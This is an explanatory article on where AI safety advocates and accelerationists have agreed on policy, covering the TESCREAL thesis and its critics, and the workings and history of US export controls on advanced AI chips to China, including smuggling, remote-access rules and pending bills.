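# Policy issues where AI safety advocates and accelerationists converged

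## The two camps and the claim that they share one ideology

Since about 2023, two camps have shaped the American debate over how fast companies should develop artificial intelligence. AI safety advocates are people and groups whose main concern in AI policy is preventing a catastrophe from advanced AI. Accelerationists believe that faster AI development is good and that most limits on it are harmful. The two camps have fought over development pauses, regulation, and open models, which anyone can download and run. Yet members of both have backed limits on the sale of advanced chips to China, faster data centre construction, and in some cases a government programme to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work.

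Some critics hold that the two camps are branches of one ideology. The camps' agreement on policy seems at first to support this view, but how strongly it does depends on what the camps believe and exactly what the critics claim.

### What each camp believes

Both camps expect AI to become powerful enough to decide humanity's future, which already sets them apart from anyone who regards it as an ordinary technology. Ethan Zuckerman, explaining the quarrel to outsiders in Prospect, wrote that "doomers" fear an advanced AI could decide to eliminate humanity, while accelerationists expect AI to solve humanity's great problems and conclude that we owe it to future generations to hurry. ("Doomer" began as an opponent's word, though some safety advocates now use it of themselves.)

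The best-known safety advocate is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who in 2000 founded the organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He argues that nobody knows how to align an AGI (make it pursue what people want it to), and that one built with present knowledge would kill everyone. *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev's 2025 comparison of manifesto-style texts about AI, quotes MIRI's view that a misaligned superintelligence would wipe out humanity "either directly or as a side-effect of other operations". The case for slowing down is that if research on making AI more capable runs ahead of alignment research, slowing it gives alignment research a chance to catch up.

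Safety advocates disagree about how much slowing this requires. Yudkowsky wants a ban, and in a 2023 article for *Time* he endorsed military strikes on data centres if nothing else would stop AGI. That year the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Others only want the government to regulate the companies.

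The most prominent accelerationist is Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who worked on the early web browsers Mosaic and Netscape. His *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) says that more technology can solve any material problem, and that slowing AI causes deaths that AI would have prevented. Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who posts under the name "Beff Jezos", started the online movement effective accelerationism, or e/acc. He puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AGI at "zero or near zero".

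The philosopher Émile Torres describes two accelerationist arguments against regulation in Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*, written soon after OpenAI's board dismissed and then reinstated Sam Altman in November 2023. The first is that the danger is negligible, so rules against it would only cause delay. The second is that even if the danger were real, a free market with a thousand competing AGIs, many of them open, would contain a bad one better than any regulator could. Someone can accept the second argument and still think the risk is serious, so opposition to regulation doesn't reliably show what a person believes about the danger.

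### Wright's four factions

Neither camp is united, and chip sales to China show this most clearly. In December 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would let China buy Nvidia's H200, an advanced AI chip. In Nonzero's *The China Chip Rorschach Test*, the journalist Robert Wright used the reaction to sort American elite opinion into four factions.

Carefree accelerationists, as Wright calls them, think faster AI progress is always better. His example is David Sacks, at the time the White House's AI "czar", who helped push the new chip policy through. Sacks also pressed for an executive order to punish states that try to regulate AI, and helped bring Persian Gulf money into AI infrastructure. China-hawk accelerationists want the same speed, but only if America beats China. They opposed the sale even though, as Wright notes, selling the chips would probably speed up AI progress overall.

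Wright's third faction is the AI safety community, which he finds "overwhelmingly" hawkish on China, at least in favouring export restrictions and worrying about who wins the race. He cites Zvi Mowshowitz, whose long AI newsletter is widely read, and who wrote that the new policy would give away much of America's AI edge for "30 pieces of silver". Wright doubts that anyone can pursue supremacy over China and also secure the international cooperation that safety would need. The remaining faction is all the other China hawks, who hold varied views on regulation but support the chip restrictions and accept that there is a race to win.

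This is a columnist's taxonomy. Wright did not count how many people belong to each faction, he names an individual for only two of the four, and he thinks none of them makes sense. But the taxonomy shows a split that the two-camp picture misses. Accelerationists disagree about chips, and the China hawks among them are closer to Mowshowitz than to Sacks on that issue. The taxonomy also implies that a safety advocate and an accelerationist who both support chip controls are joining a coalition that would exist without either of them.

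### People and companies that are hard to place

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is the most disputed case. Former OpenAI vice-presidents founded it in 2021, and much of its early money came from people close to the safety movement. According to Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, it raised $704 million within a year, including $500 million from the businesses of Sam Bankman-Fried, then a prominent effective altruist and later notorious for the fraud at his cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, also invested. But Anthropic builds the kind of system that the institute wanted to pause, and Torres's reference-work entry *TESCREAL* lists it with DeepMind and OpenAI among the companies racing to AGI. Anthropic belongs with the safety advocates if membership depends on stated concern, but the case for including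 it is much weaker if conduct is the test.

Leopold Aschenbrenner is hard to place in either camp because he shares the safety advocates' view of the danger and much of the China-hawk accelerationists' sense of urgency. He worked on the OpenAI team responsible for controlling AI systems smarter than people, and in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024) he takes the danger of losing control seriously. In the same essays he argues that the United States must reach superintelligence before China does.

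Others move between positions or hold parts of both. Altman has argued for government regulation of AGI projects, which Torres takes to mean that he is partly in the safety camp. Elon Musk signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause and founded an AI company, xAI, within months. Emmett Shear, who ran OpenAI for the few days Altman was gone, has called himself a doomer who is "basically e/acc on literally everything" except the attempt to build human-level AI. The critics regard this combination of views as typical of the safety camp.

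### The thesis at its strongest

*The TESCREAL Bundle*, by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and Torres, a former longtermist who now opposes the movement, is the best-known statement of the claim that the two camps share one ideology. *First Monday* published it in April 2024, in a special issue that the dblp computer science bibliography lists as "Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power".

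TESCREAL is an acronym for seven movements. Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to re-engineer themselves into something "posthuman". Torres treats the next three as varieties of it: extropianism, a libertarian version from the late 1980s; singularitarianism, the belief that self-improving AI will cause a rupture in history; and cosmism, the hope of redesigning the universe. Rationalism is a community devoted to better reasoning that formed around Yudkowsky's website LessWrong. Effective altruists use evidence and calculation to find how to do the most good. Longtermists, whose movement grew out of effective altruism, give great moral weight to the enormous number of people who might live in the far future.

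The argument that the two camps share one ideology begins with their common origins. In *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* (Truthdig, June 2023), Torres compares the movements to suburban sprawl, a cluster of towns with no clear borders between them. Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom both took part in the early Extropian movement, and longtermists later pioneered AI safety as a field. Accelerationists share this background. Verdon named his company Extropic, and he says that e/acc adds "pinches of cosmism" to accelerationism. MIRI, now in the safety camp, was originally called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and its mission was to speed AI up.

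Some of the same few donors also funded both the early warnings about AGI and one of the first serious attempts to build it. Peter Thiel gave Yudkowsky's institute more than $1.6 million, according to Globaia. He also invested in DeepMind, as did Musk and Tallinn.

Torres then compares the futures the two camps want. William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, argues that if future civilisation will be good enough, we should hope it will also be big, and he bases a moral case for settling space on this. Verdon wants humanity to spread beyond the Earth and climb the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by whether they use the energy of a planet, a star or a galaxy. In an appendix to his book on existential risk, Toby Ord, another founder of effective altruism, extends the scale to a civilisation that uses the energy of the entire universe. Both camps fear stagnation, talk of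 preserving consciousness in the cosmos, and expect AGI to make this future possible.

The remaining disagreement is about the risk on the way. Torres pictures a map of ideologies five feet across, on which accelerationism and effective altruism lie about an inch apart. AI ethics, the field concerned with present harms such as biased algorithms and exploited workers, lies some three feet from both. Torres therefore considers the quarrel between the camps "a family dispute". According to Anuja Jaiswal's *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2025), Gebru and Torres argue in the 2024 paper that the AGI utopia and the AGI apocalypse are "two sides of the same coin", since prominent figures who warn of extinction also maintain that the benefits justify trying to build AGI. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a web page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, repeats Torres's judgement that the two visions of the future are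 "more or less identical".

### Three claims inside the thesis

The thesis that the two camps share one ideology combines claims about history, values and practical programme, and a reader can accept one of these without the others.

The claim of a common history is the best supported, since the shared mailing lists, founders and donors are matters of record. Gebru and Torres also trace the whole bundle to twentieth-century eugenics through Julian Huxley, who promoted transhumanism and was president of the British Eugenics Society. That link is more contentious, but it concerns both camps alike and does little to settle how close they are now. A common history also doesn't determine what people believe today. Yudkowsky went from wanting to accelerate AI to wanting to ban it, and Torres left the movement altogether.

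The evidence that the two camps share values is mixed. Torres grants that they want to maximise different things. Verdon wants a civilisation that uses ever more energy, while longtermists want as much moral value as possible, which they may understand as the total of pleasurable experience. Torres suggests that using more energy might be the best way to produce that value. If so, the camps would agree only on means, and their agreement would end once using more energy was no longer the best way to produce moral value.

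Oldenburg and Papyshev offer a partial check on this claim by comparing MIRI's *The Problem* with Andreessen's manifesto. They found that MIRI puts safety and survival first and makes any better future conditional on them, while the manifesto celebrates ambition, risk-taking and achievement, treats trust in markets as close to a moral principle, and holds caution in contempt. On this reading the two are far apart. However, Oldenburg and Papyshev took only one text per group and chose the groups by how each assesses risk, so their selection built in some of the contrast. A statement of a problem is also unlikely to describe anyone's hopes for a future in space. Torres's selection favors similarity, because MacAskill and Ord are the safety camp's most expansive philosophers, and somebody who worries mainly about AI-designed pathogens need not share their view of the cosmos. The claim of common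 values seems about right for a number of leading figures but unproven for the people around them.

Agreement about policy is mainly relevant to the claim that the two camps share a practical programme, which Torres has put in two ways. According to the reference-work entry, the TESCREAL view requires humanity to build AGI "as quickly as possible" while keeping it under its builders' control. That describes the companies reasonably well, but not Yudkowsky, who wants the work stopped. It fits awkwardly even with a request for a six-month pause.

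Torres makes the claim more carefully in the essay on e/acc, saying that many longtermists oppose government regulation in general but make an exception for AGI and a few other advanced technologies. The best evidence for this comes from Rob Bensinger of MIRI. When someone asked online whether there was an e/acc for everything except nuclear weapons, bioweapons, AI-enabled warfare and authoritarian surveillance, Bensinger replied that the usual term for such a person was "doomer". If that is typical, the two camps should agree readily about growth and construction and disagree wherever a policy touches AGI itself. It is harder to say what agreement on policy shows about ideology, but evidence from policy could at least count for or against this version of the thesis.

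### Brennan's objection and Torres's answer

Ozy Brennan's essay *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, in the magazine *Asterisk*, is the fullest reply to Torres. Brennan concedes that Yudkowsky and Andreessen can only disagree as they do because they share several assumptions. Both believe that human minds are not special, that the future will become very strange very quickly, that AI is among the technologies that matter most, and that intelligences descended from humanity can and should spread across the stars. Brennan compares this to explaining American politics to a medieval peasant, who would notice that Republicans and Democrats both believe in elections, free criticism of those in charge and equal laws. Those shared beliefs could be called liberal democracy, but they don't imply that the parties want the same things.

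Brennan objects that Torres confuses the premises of a conversation with the beliefs of everyone who takes part in it. An effective altruist may find the arguments about dangerous AI convincing and still reject transhumanism and extropianism, which Brennan says is not uncommon. Brennan argues that Torres too often writes as though anyone who holds one of the seven views holds them all.

Much of the rest of the essay attacks Torres's hostility to economic growth and technological progress, a criticism that has no bearing on whether the thesis is true. Torres, the thesis's main author, supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one. On that question Torres is closer to Yudkowsky than Yudkowsky is to Andreessen, and no one would attribute Torres's agreement with Yudkowsky to a shared ideology.

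Torres has denied holding the view Brennan describes. In an FAQ on the acronym from around the same time, Torres wrote that not everyone who identifies with one or more of its letters is a TESCREAList, and that effective altruists concerned only with global poverty or animal welfare would not count. The 2024 paper contains a similar caution. Jaiswal quotes Gebru and Torres as saying that these ideologies drive the AGI race, although "not everyone associated with the goal of building AGI subscribes to these worldviews".

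This answers only part of the objection. The FAQ exempts people who do not care about AGI at all, but Brennan's example was someone who cares about it a great deal and rejects the cosmic future. Torres's definitions do not settle whether that person is a TESCREAList. The June 2023 Truthdig essay first defines a TESCREAList as someone who endorses "most or all" of the bundle, and later as anyone with links to more than one of its parts. An effective altruist who reads LessWrong and worries about AI probably does not meet the first definition but certainly meets the second. Neither Torres nor Brennan says how many such people there are. The thesis is therefore easiest to defend as a claim about founders, funders and the assumptions they handed on, and harder to defend as it extends to the rank and file who write policy papers and lobby Congress.

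### Three levels of agreement, and four issues

Two parties can agree about a policy at three levels. They may want the same outcome. They may back the same instrument, such as an export ban, a faster permit or a public programme. Or they may agree on the details, such as which chips the ban covers, which environmental reviews the permit skips, or who runs the programme and who can stop it. Convergence here means that members of both camps back the same instrument, whatever their reasons.

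People can easily agree on a goal but not on a policy, or the reverse. Carefree and China-hawk accelerationists both want AI to advance very fast, but they disagree about selling chips to China. A safety advocate and an accelerationist might both support chip controls, the first to gain time for caution and the second to help America pull ahead. They would vote for the same bill, but might disagree as soon as they had to decide how America should use its lead.

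Four issues have drawn support from both camps:

- Chip controls are American rules that restrict sales to China of advanced AI chips and of the machines that make them.
- Permitting and power proposals would shorten the approvals that data centres need and increase the supply of electricity to run them.
- The race argument holds that a policy is right because it helps the United States reach advanced AI before China, and people in both camps use it to defend quite different measures.
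- A government AGI project would be a state-funded or state-run programme with the stated aim of building AGI, which supporters and opponents alike often compare with the Manhattan Project.

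## How US chip controls on China work

American chip controls are a licensing system. A company must get permission from the US Department of Commerce before sending certain chips, or the machines that make them, to China. How strict the policy is depends on which products need a licence and how the department treats applications, and both have changed repeatedly since 2022.

### Licences and the countries they cover

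The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency in charge of the controls, gets its authority from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The act lets BIS list goods and require a licence to export them, re-export them from one foreign country to another, or transfer them within a country. Unlike most federal agencies, BIS can change its rules without first asking for public comment, which is one reason the policy has moved so quickly.

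BIS also sets a standard of review for each product and destination. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse an application unless there is a strong reason to grant it, while under case-by-case review they have no default answer. A change of standard can matter as much as a change to the list. In January 2026, BIS moved exports of Nvidia's H200 to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. These exports still need a licence, but before the change an applicant had almost no chance of getting one.

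The controls apply to Macau and to "Country Group D:5", the countries under an American arms embargo. China is in the group and, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), includes Hong Kong for this purpose. The licence requirement also covers companies headquartered in these places, so a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore needs a licence for an advanced chip just as its parent in Shanghai does.

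### How the rules measure a chip

BIS decides which chips need a licence mainly by a score called total processing performance, or TPP. TPP is the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. A chip can usually do about twice as many operations when the numbers are half as long, so multiplying by bit length keeps the score about the same whichever number format the manufacturer chooses.

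The H200, for example, performs 989.5 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. posts official H200 and MI325X AI GPU export rules to China*. Multiplying 989.5 by 16 gives a total processing performance (TPP) of 15,832. The older H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP. The two chips use the same processor, but the H200 has more and faster memory.

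Since the October 2023 revision, a data-centre chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more has needed a licence for China. A chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 also needs one if its "performance density", roughly its TPP divided by its area, is at least 5.92, according to the Japanese firm TIMEWELL. The density test catches small, efficient chips that a buyer could combine in large numbers. Nvidia designed the H20 to stay below both limits. It performs 296 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of 2,368, about half the 4,800 limit.

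| Chip | Trillion operations per second | Bit length | TPP | Against the 2023 limit of 4,800 | Against the 2026 ceiling of 21,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 296 | 8 | 2,368 | Below | Below |
| Nvidia H100 | 1,979 | 8 | 15,832 | Above | Below |
| Nvidia H200 | 989.5 | 16 | 15,832 | Above | Below |
| AMD MI325X | 1,300 | 16 | 20,800 | Above | Below |

The H200 is thus at about 3.3 times the 2023 limit. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* gives a higher figure of nine times the permitted maximum, and the Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) gives almost ten. Both figures seem to be based on the lower limit of 1,600, which applies only to dense chips.

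The last column of the table shows a different kind of limit. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January 2026, moved chips with a TPP below 21,000 from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, provided that their memory bandwidth (how much data the processor can exchange with its memory each second) is also below 6,500 gigabytes per second. These chips still need a licence. The H200 has a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second and AMD's MI325X has 6,000. The rule names both chips as examples, and the MI325X's TPP is only one per cent below the ceiling, so the bureau probably chose the numbers to fit them.

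The memory test addresses a weakness in the 2023 limits. The speed of inference, or running a trained model, usually depends more on how fast a chip can read its memory than on how fast it can calculate. Institute for Progress' *The H20 Problem* found the H20 about 20% faster at inference than the banned H100, although its TPP is only 15% as high. Because the 2023 limits covered only processing, China could still buy the H20, even as inference was becoming more important.

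Another weakness of scoring chips one at a time is that a buyer can make up for slower chips by buying more. The Institute for Progress, a think tank that has pressed for tighter controls, estimated that a Chinese laboratory could match a training cluster of Blackwells, Nvidia's next generation of chips, with a cluster of H200s that costs about 50% more. If that is right, the number of H200s China is allowed to buy matters about as much as the speed of each one.

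### Machines, memory and goods made abroad

A ban on chip sales would achieve little if China could make equally good chips itself. The controls have therefore covered chipmaking machines since October 2022. In December 2024 BIS added more machines and also high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of fast memory that sit beside the processor in an AI chip. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) counts eight new and eight revised entries on the control list.

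These controls work slowly, and their effect is hard to separate from the ordinary difficulty of making advanced chips. The Institute for Progress forecast that China would produce 1–2% as much AI chip capacity as the United States in 2026, with processors and high-bandwidth memory as the bottlenecks. It also expected Huawei, the leading Chinese chip designer, to have no chip that matches the H200 before the end of 2027.

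American law would not ordinarily apply to many of these goods. Nvidia designs its chips in the United States, but the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, and a chip can go from Taiwan to China without entering the United States. The foreign direct product rule subjects a foreign-made item to US export law if it was made with American technology or software, or in a plant that depends on them. Almost every advanced chip factory uses some American equipment, so the rule covers nearly all advanced chips. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that a covered chip stays covered after a foreign manufacturer builds it into a server.

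The rule depends on foreign companies being willing to comply, and a company that refuses can lose access to American goods. It also causes friction with allies, because the United States is in effect telling Dutch, Japanese and Taiwanese companies whom they may sell to.

### From the first rule to the H200 sales

The Biden administration issued the first broad controls on chips and chipmaking machines on 7 October 2022. They covered a chip only if it was fast at both calculating and exchanging data with other chips, and Nvidia soon offered versions for China with slower connections. BIS dropped the connection test a year later, as National Law Review (2023) reported, and Nvidia responded with the H20.

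In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have sorted every country into tiers for chip licences, and it put controls on some model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Industry and allied governments protested. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but left it formally in place for another eighteen months.

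The new administration's policy on China then changed direction several times. It stopped H20 sales in April 2025 and agreed to license them again that summer. Chinese regulators then banned H20 imports, ostensibly to promote domestic chips. In the autumn President Trump refused to let Nvidia sell China a cut-down Blackwell chip. In December he agreed to sales of the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power, on condition that the US government receive 25% of the proceeds.

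To collect the money, the government routes the chips through the United States. According to Tom's Hardware's *US eases Nvidia export restrictions*, TSMC makes each H200 in Taiwan, then the chip goes to the United States for inspection, and the government takes its 25% there before the chip goes on to China. The government probably does this because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports but allows duties on imports. The January 2026 rule fits this design, since it offers case-by-case review only to exports from the United States, while shipments straight from a foreign factory still face a presumption of denial. At the same time, the government raised tariffs on chips within the same performance limits, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026).

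### What an exporter must show

An exporter that wants case-by-case review has to certify a good deal:

- American customers come first. Sales to China may not delay any American order for advanced chips, or take factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users.
- For each product, the total processing power sent to China may not exceed half of what the company has shipped to customers in the United States since the product went on sale.
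- The chips are not for military or intelligence use, and the Chinese customer will screen anyone who uses them remotely.
- An independent laboratory in the United States tests every shipment, though it may test a sample instead of each chip.

The second condition is the closest the controls come to limiting quantity. *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites an estimate by the Center for a New American Security that Nvidia may have sold around two million H200s in the United States. If so, about a million could go to China. That limit is high, and it rises as Nvidia sells more H200s in the United States.

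### Licences granted and chips delivered

In November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee released figures on how the department had used its discretion. Between December 2025 and May 2026, companies asked for permission to sell China 3.4 million chips, and the department approved more than 879,000, or about a quarter. Applications for the rest may have been refused, withdrawn or still pending. For comparison, Colossus, xAI's data centre and one of the biggest in the world, ran on about 230,000 chips in June 2025.

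Critics of the sales can fairly cite the 879,000 as the amount the administration was willing to allow, but not as the amount China received. Several things can stop a sale after BIS grants a licence. The exporter must have chips to spare after serving its American customers, each shipment must pass its laboratory test, and the buyer must want the chips at a price that includes Washington's 25%. Beijing must also let them in. It had blocked the H20, and it delayed before approving imports of the H200, according to Reuters and *Wall Street Journal* reports cited in PC Gamer's *China reportedly approves imports of Nvidia's H200 GPU*.

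Nvidia seems to have sold far fewer H200s to China than the US has licensed. Maggie Eastland reported for Bloomberg on 4 December 2026 that the company has stopped selling licensed H200s and has told investors to expect no revenue from China, though it took in $2.4 billion there from less advanced chips in the three months to October. The licences may therefore have added much less to Chinese computing power than one would expect from the headline number, but it is unclear how many H200s arrived before Nvidia stopped selling them.

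### Smuggling and rented computing power

Licensing only covers sales that someone declares, so smugglers buy chips through a company in a third country, which can order them lawfully and then send them on to China. BIS now considers the risk of this unusually high in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

Renting is simpler, because a Chinese company can leave the chips in a data centre in Malaysia and use them over the internet. Until November 2026 the controls generally restricted shipments of chips and did not stop Chinese companies from renting capacity abroad, as A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains. For training a model, renting is nearly as good as owning the hardware, although the foreign provider could cut off access.

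Megaspeed International, based in Singapore, provides computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia, and investigators also suspect it of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China. ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026) gives the government's timeline. The Commerce Department began investigating in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. The next month, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. In November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained that Commerce had been late to restrict sales to the company.

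Days later, on 16 November, the Bureau of Industry and Security released *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on the 19th. Commerce wrote much less of it than usual, and in its press release the department credits the Treasury and the National Security Council. The rule uses the term "super intelligence" because an executive order has replaced "artificial intelligence" with it in government documents.

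The rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the exporter knows that the data centre gives a Chinese-headquartered company access to more than 12 million TPP in total. That equals about 758 H200s, at 15,832 TPP each. This is a low threshold for companies that train leading models. Colossus had 200,000 H100s and H200s in 2025, more than 260 times as many. Operators cannot avoid the threshold by spreading the work over several sites, because BIS counts linked data centres together.

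A data centre that takes on a large Chinese customer after the chips have arrived then needs a licence. Data centres that already had such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get one. BIS exempted systems that recommend products on shopping sites and posts on social media because it does not consider them a comparable threat. The same rule formally abolishes the Diffusion Rule and requires licences for advanced chips sent to the five countries with a high smuggling risk, unless the user belongs to an American company.

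The rule's effectiveness will depend on how well data centre operators know their customers. Exporters must keep records of an operator's checks and treat it as a warning sign if the operator cannot say who owns its clients. A Chinese company that rents through an intermediary is still covered, but BIS will have trouble finding it if the intermediary lies. BIS will also review applications case by case, so a future official could approve large rentals without changing the rule. The status of older contracts is also in dispute, with Morrison Foerster calling some of BIS's claims about the legality of earlier rentals "significant but contestable".

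### Three bills in the annual defence package

The policy described so far depends on decisions that the Commerce Department can reverse. Three bills before Congress would write parts of the policy into law, and each addresses a different way China could get computing power.

The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of chips at the level of Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. Trump has repeatedly said he does not want China to have these chips, so the ban would mainly prevent him from changing his mind. As Eastland describes the act, it would not by itself end sales of the H200, which is one generation older. It also has provisions against Chinese companies using advanced chips abroad remotely, which would put the aim of the November rule into statute.

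The Chip Security Act, which is aimed at smuggling, would direct Commerce to require that advanced AI chips sent abroad have some means of location tracking or inventory monitoring. An industry group that includes Nvidia had earlier called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. Then, in the week of Eastland's report, Nvidia announced that it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to install software that can locate its processors for government audits. Tracking would help catch shipments that end up in the wrong country, but it would do little about rented computing power, because renting a chip doesn't require moving it.

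The MATCH Act covers chipmaking machines. The most important foreign suppliers are ASML, a Dutch company whose scanners print circuits onto silicon, and the Japanese toolmaker Tokyo Electron. American officials would first have a period to negotiate matching restrictions with allied governments. After that, the administration would have to impose controls on the foreign companies directly. An earlier draft would have banned those companies from servicing restricted machines already in China, but the current one would allow it with American permission. This concession matters because the machines need regular maintenance, but ASML still has a lot to lose, since it expects about 20% of its revenue this year to come from China.

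None of the three measures was law on 4 December 2026. The House had passed its version of the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act, by 219 votes to 206 on 22 July. House and Senate leaders later agreed to attach the three measures to the final package. On 3 December Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval they needed, according to people who spoke to Eastland anonymously. Those people expected the text to appear within days. Both chambers must still pass the package before the president can sign it. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the three measures have a good chance of becoming law.

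## Why safety advocates and some accelerationists support chip controls

Safety advocates who support chip controls mostly want time to be careful, while the accelerationists who support them want the United States to win. Other safety advocates think the controls make a catastrophe more likely.

### Matheny, CSET and the October 2022 rule

People with ties to the safety movement argued for chip controls at least two years before the Commerce Department imposed them. The best known is Jason Matheny, who had worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Nick Bostrom's research centre. In 2019 he became the founding director of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. Its first large grant came from Open Philanthropy, the biggest funder of effective altruist work. Matheny also sat on the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence,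 which the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt chaired. The commission recommended that the United States stay at least two generations ahead of China in advanced chips. In September 2020 Matheny urged the House Budget Committee to back multilateral controls on chipmaking equipment.

Matheny's colleagues at CSET made similar recommendations. Carrick Flynn, who had also come from the Oxford institute, published a brief on export controls for AI in February 2020. Saif Khan wrote repeatedly about chip controls, and in March 2021 he told the Senate that America needed them "to ensure that democracies lead in advanced chips". The following month he became a director for technology and national security on the National Security Council staff. Matheny also took a senior White House technology post in 2021. In July 2022, three months before the rule came out, he left to run RAND, a research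 organisation that advises the government.

Some critics go beyond what is documented and credit longtermists with the rule itself. Khan probably worked on it, given his job, but that doesn't show whose arguments persuaded the officials who made the decision. Motives are even harder to establish, because the Commerce Department and Khan both made arguments that any China hawk could have made. The department justified the rule by citing China's use of supercomputers to design nuclear and hypersonic weapons and to monitor its own citizens, and Khan had spoken to the Senate about democracies leading.

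Safety advocates may also have had reasons they kept private. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the podcast and newsletter ChinaTalk in February 2025 that he had long thought it very important to keep America ahead of China but was only now talking about it.

### A lead to spend on safety

Amodei gave the fullest version of the safety argument in that interview, after the host, Jordan Schneider, asked how someone who had warned about AI races came to support export controls.

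Amodei argues that if the United States and China are neck and neck in AI, each has strong economic and military reasons to keep going, and neither can safely stop alone. Opponents of American AI laws say that if the United States slowed itself down, China would overtake it, and Amodei thinks they are "absolutely correct". Yet he also thinks American companies need time to make their systems safe, which a large lead over China would give them. Trying to gain that lead by speeding up would use the time the companies need, so he favors slowing China with export controls. With a two-year lead, he suggested, America might spend six months on safety and still be in front, though he added that the plan "may be futile".

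America's AI lead over China is less than two years. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on the contest with China, sets a target of 12 to 24 months and describes the current lead as "at least several months". Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average. Amodei's six months of caution would use up nearly all of a seven-month lead.

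A slowdown might shrink the American lead by less than this subtraction implies, because Chinese companies depend on American ones. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates the effect. The leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, which on past trends should put them about 13 months ahead. The Institute for Progress estimates that Chinese companies close half of that gap through distillation, which means training a model on the output of a better one. If American companies held each new model back for six months of testing, Chinese companies would have nothing newer to copy during that time, and the gap might hardly change. Limiting the compute that American companies use would reduce the lead more, though probably not eliminate it. These estimates rest on other estimates, and the evidence on distillation is thin.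 If they are roughly right, however, the lead is already big enough for American companies to start slowing down.

The last step is the weakest, because the chip rules don't require anyone to use their lead for safety work. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei asked for both a slowdown and restrictions on chips and chipmaking machines, so that China could not overtake America in the meantime. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk, if companies used it to work on alignment.

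President Trump refused. Alberto Romero, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The companies could still slow down together, but Amodei concedes that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need the government's help. Safety advocates who support controls to buy time are therefore relying on a later decision, perhaps by a later president, and the controls do not make that decision more likely.

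### Chips are easier to count than ideas

Some safety advocates support chip controls because chips are the part of AI that governments can most easily regulate. Only a few factories make advanced chips, and the strongest models need many of them, whereas governments can't stop ideas from crossing borders. Tarun Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to chips and chipmaking tools the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap.

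Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025) that chips are harder to smuggle in larger quantities. He wrote that AI smarter than almost all people would require millions of chips and cost at least tens of billions of dollars. The Chinese company DeepSeek had just come close to the leading American models with a reported 50,000 chips, worth about $1 billion. Amodei didn't think this showed that the controls had failed, because $1 billion of trade can be hidden, but $10 billion is hard to hide and $100 billion is harder. A million chips might also be physically difficult to smuggle, he wrote.

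Smugglers seem to have moved more chips into China than Amodei expected. Feith (2026), in *AI and the American Dream*, cites an independent estimate that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China illegally through 2025, with a middle estimate of about 660,000, or a third of China's total computing power. The range is very wide, but even its lower end is several times DeepSeek's reported stock. At the $20,000 a chip that Amodei's DeepSeek figures imply, 660,000 chips would be worth about $13 billion, more than he thought anyone could easily hide. Federal prosecutors have also charged a co-founder of the server company Super Micro over an alleged $2.5 billion scheme to send restricted chips to China through Malaysia. Chips are easy to count when they leave the factory but much harder to count after a few resales. That is a good reason to track them, but it makes the controls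 less attractive to anyone who hoped they would be simple to enforce.

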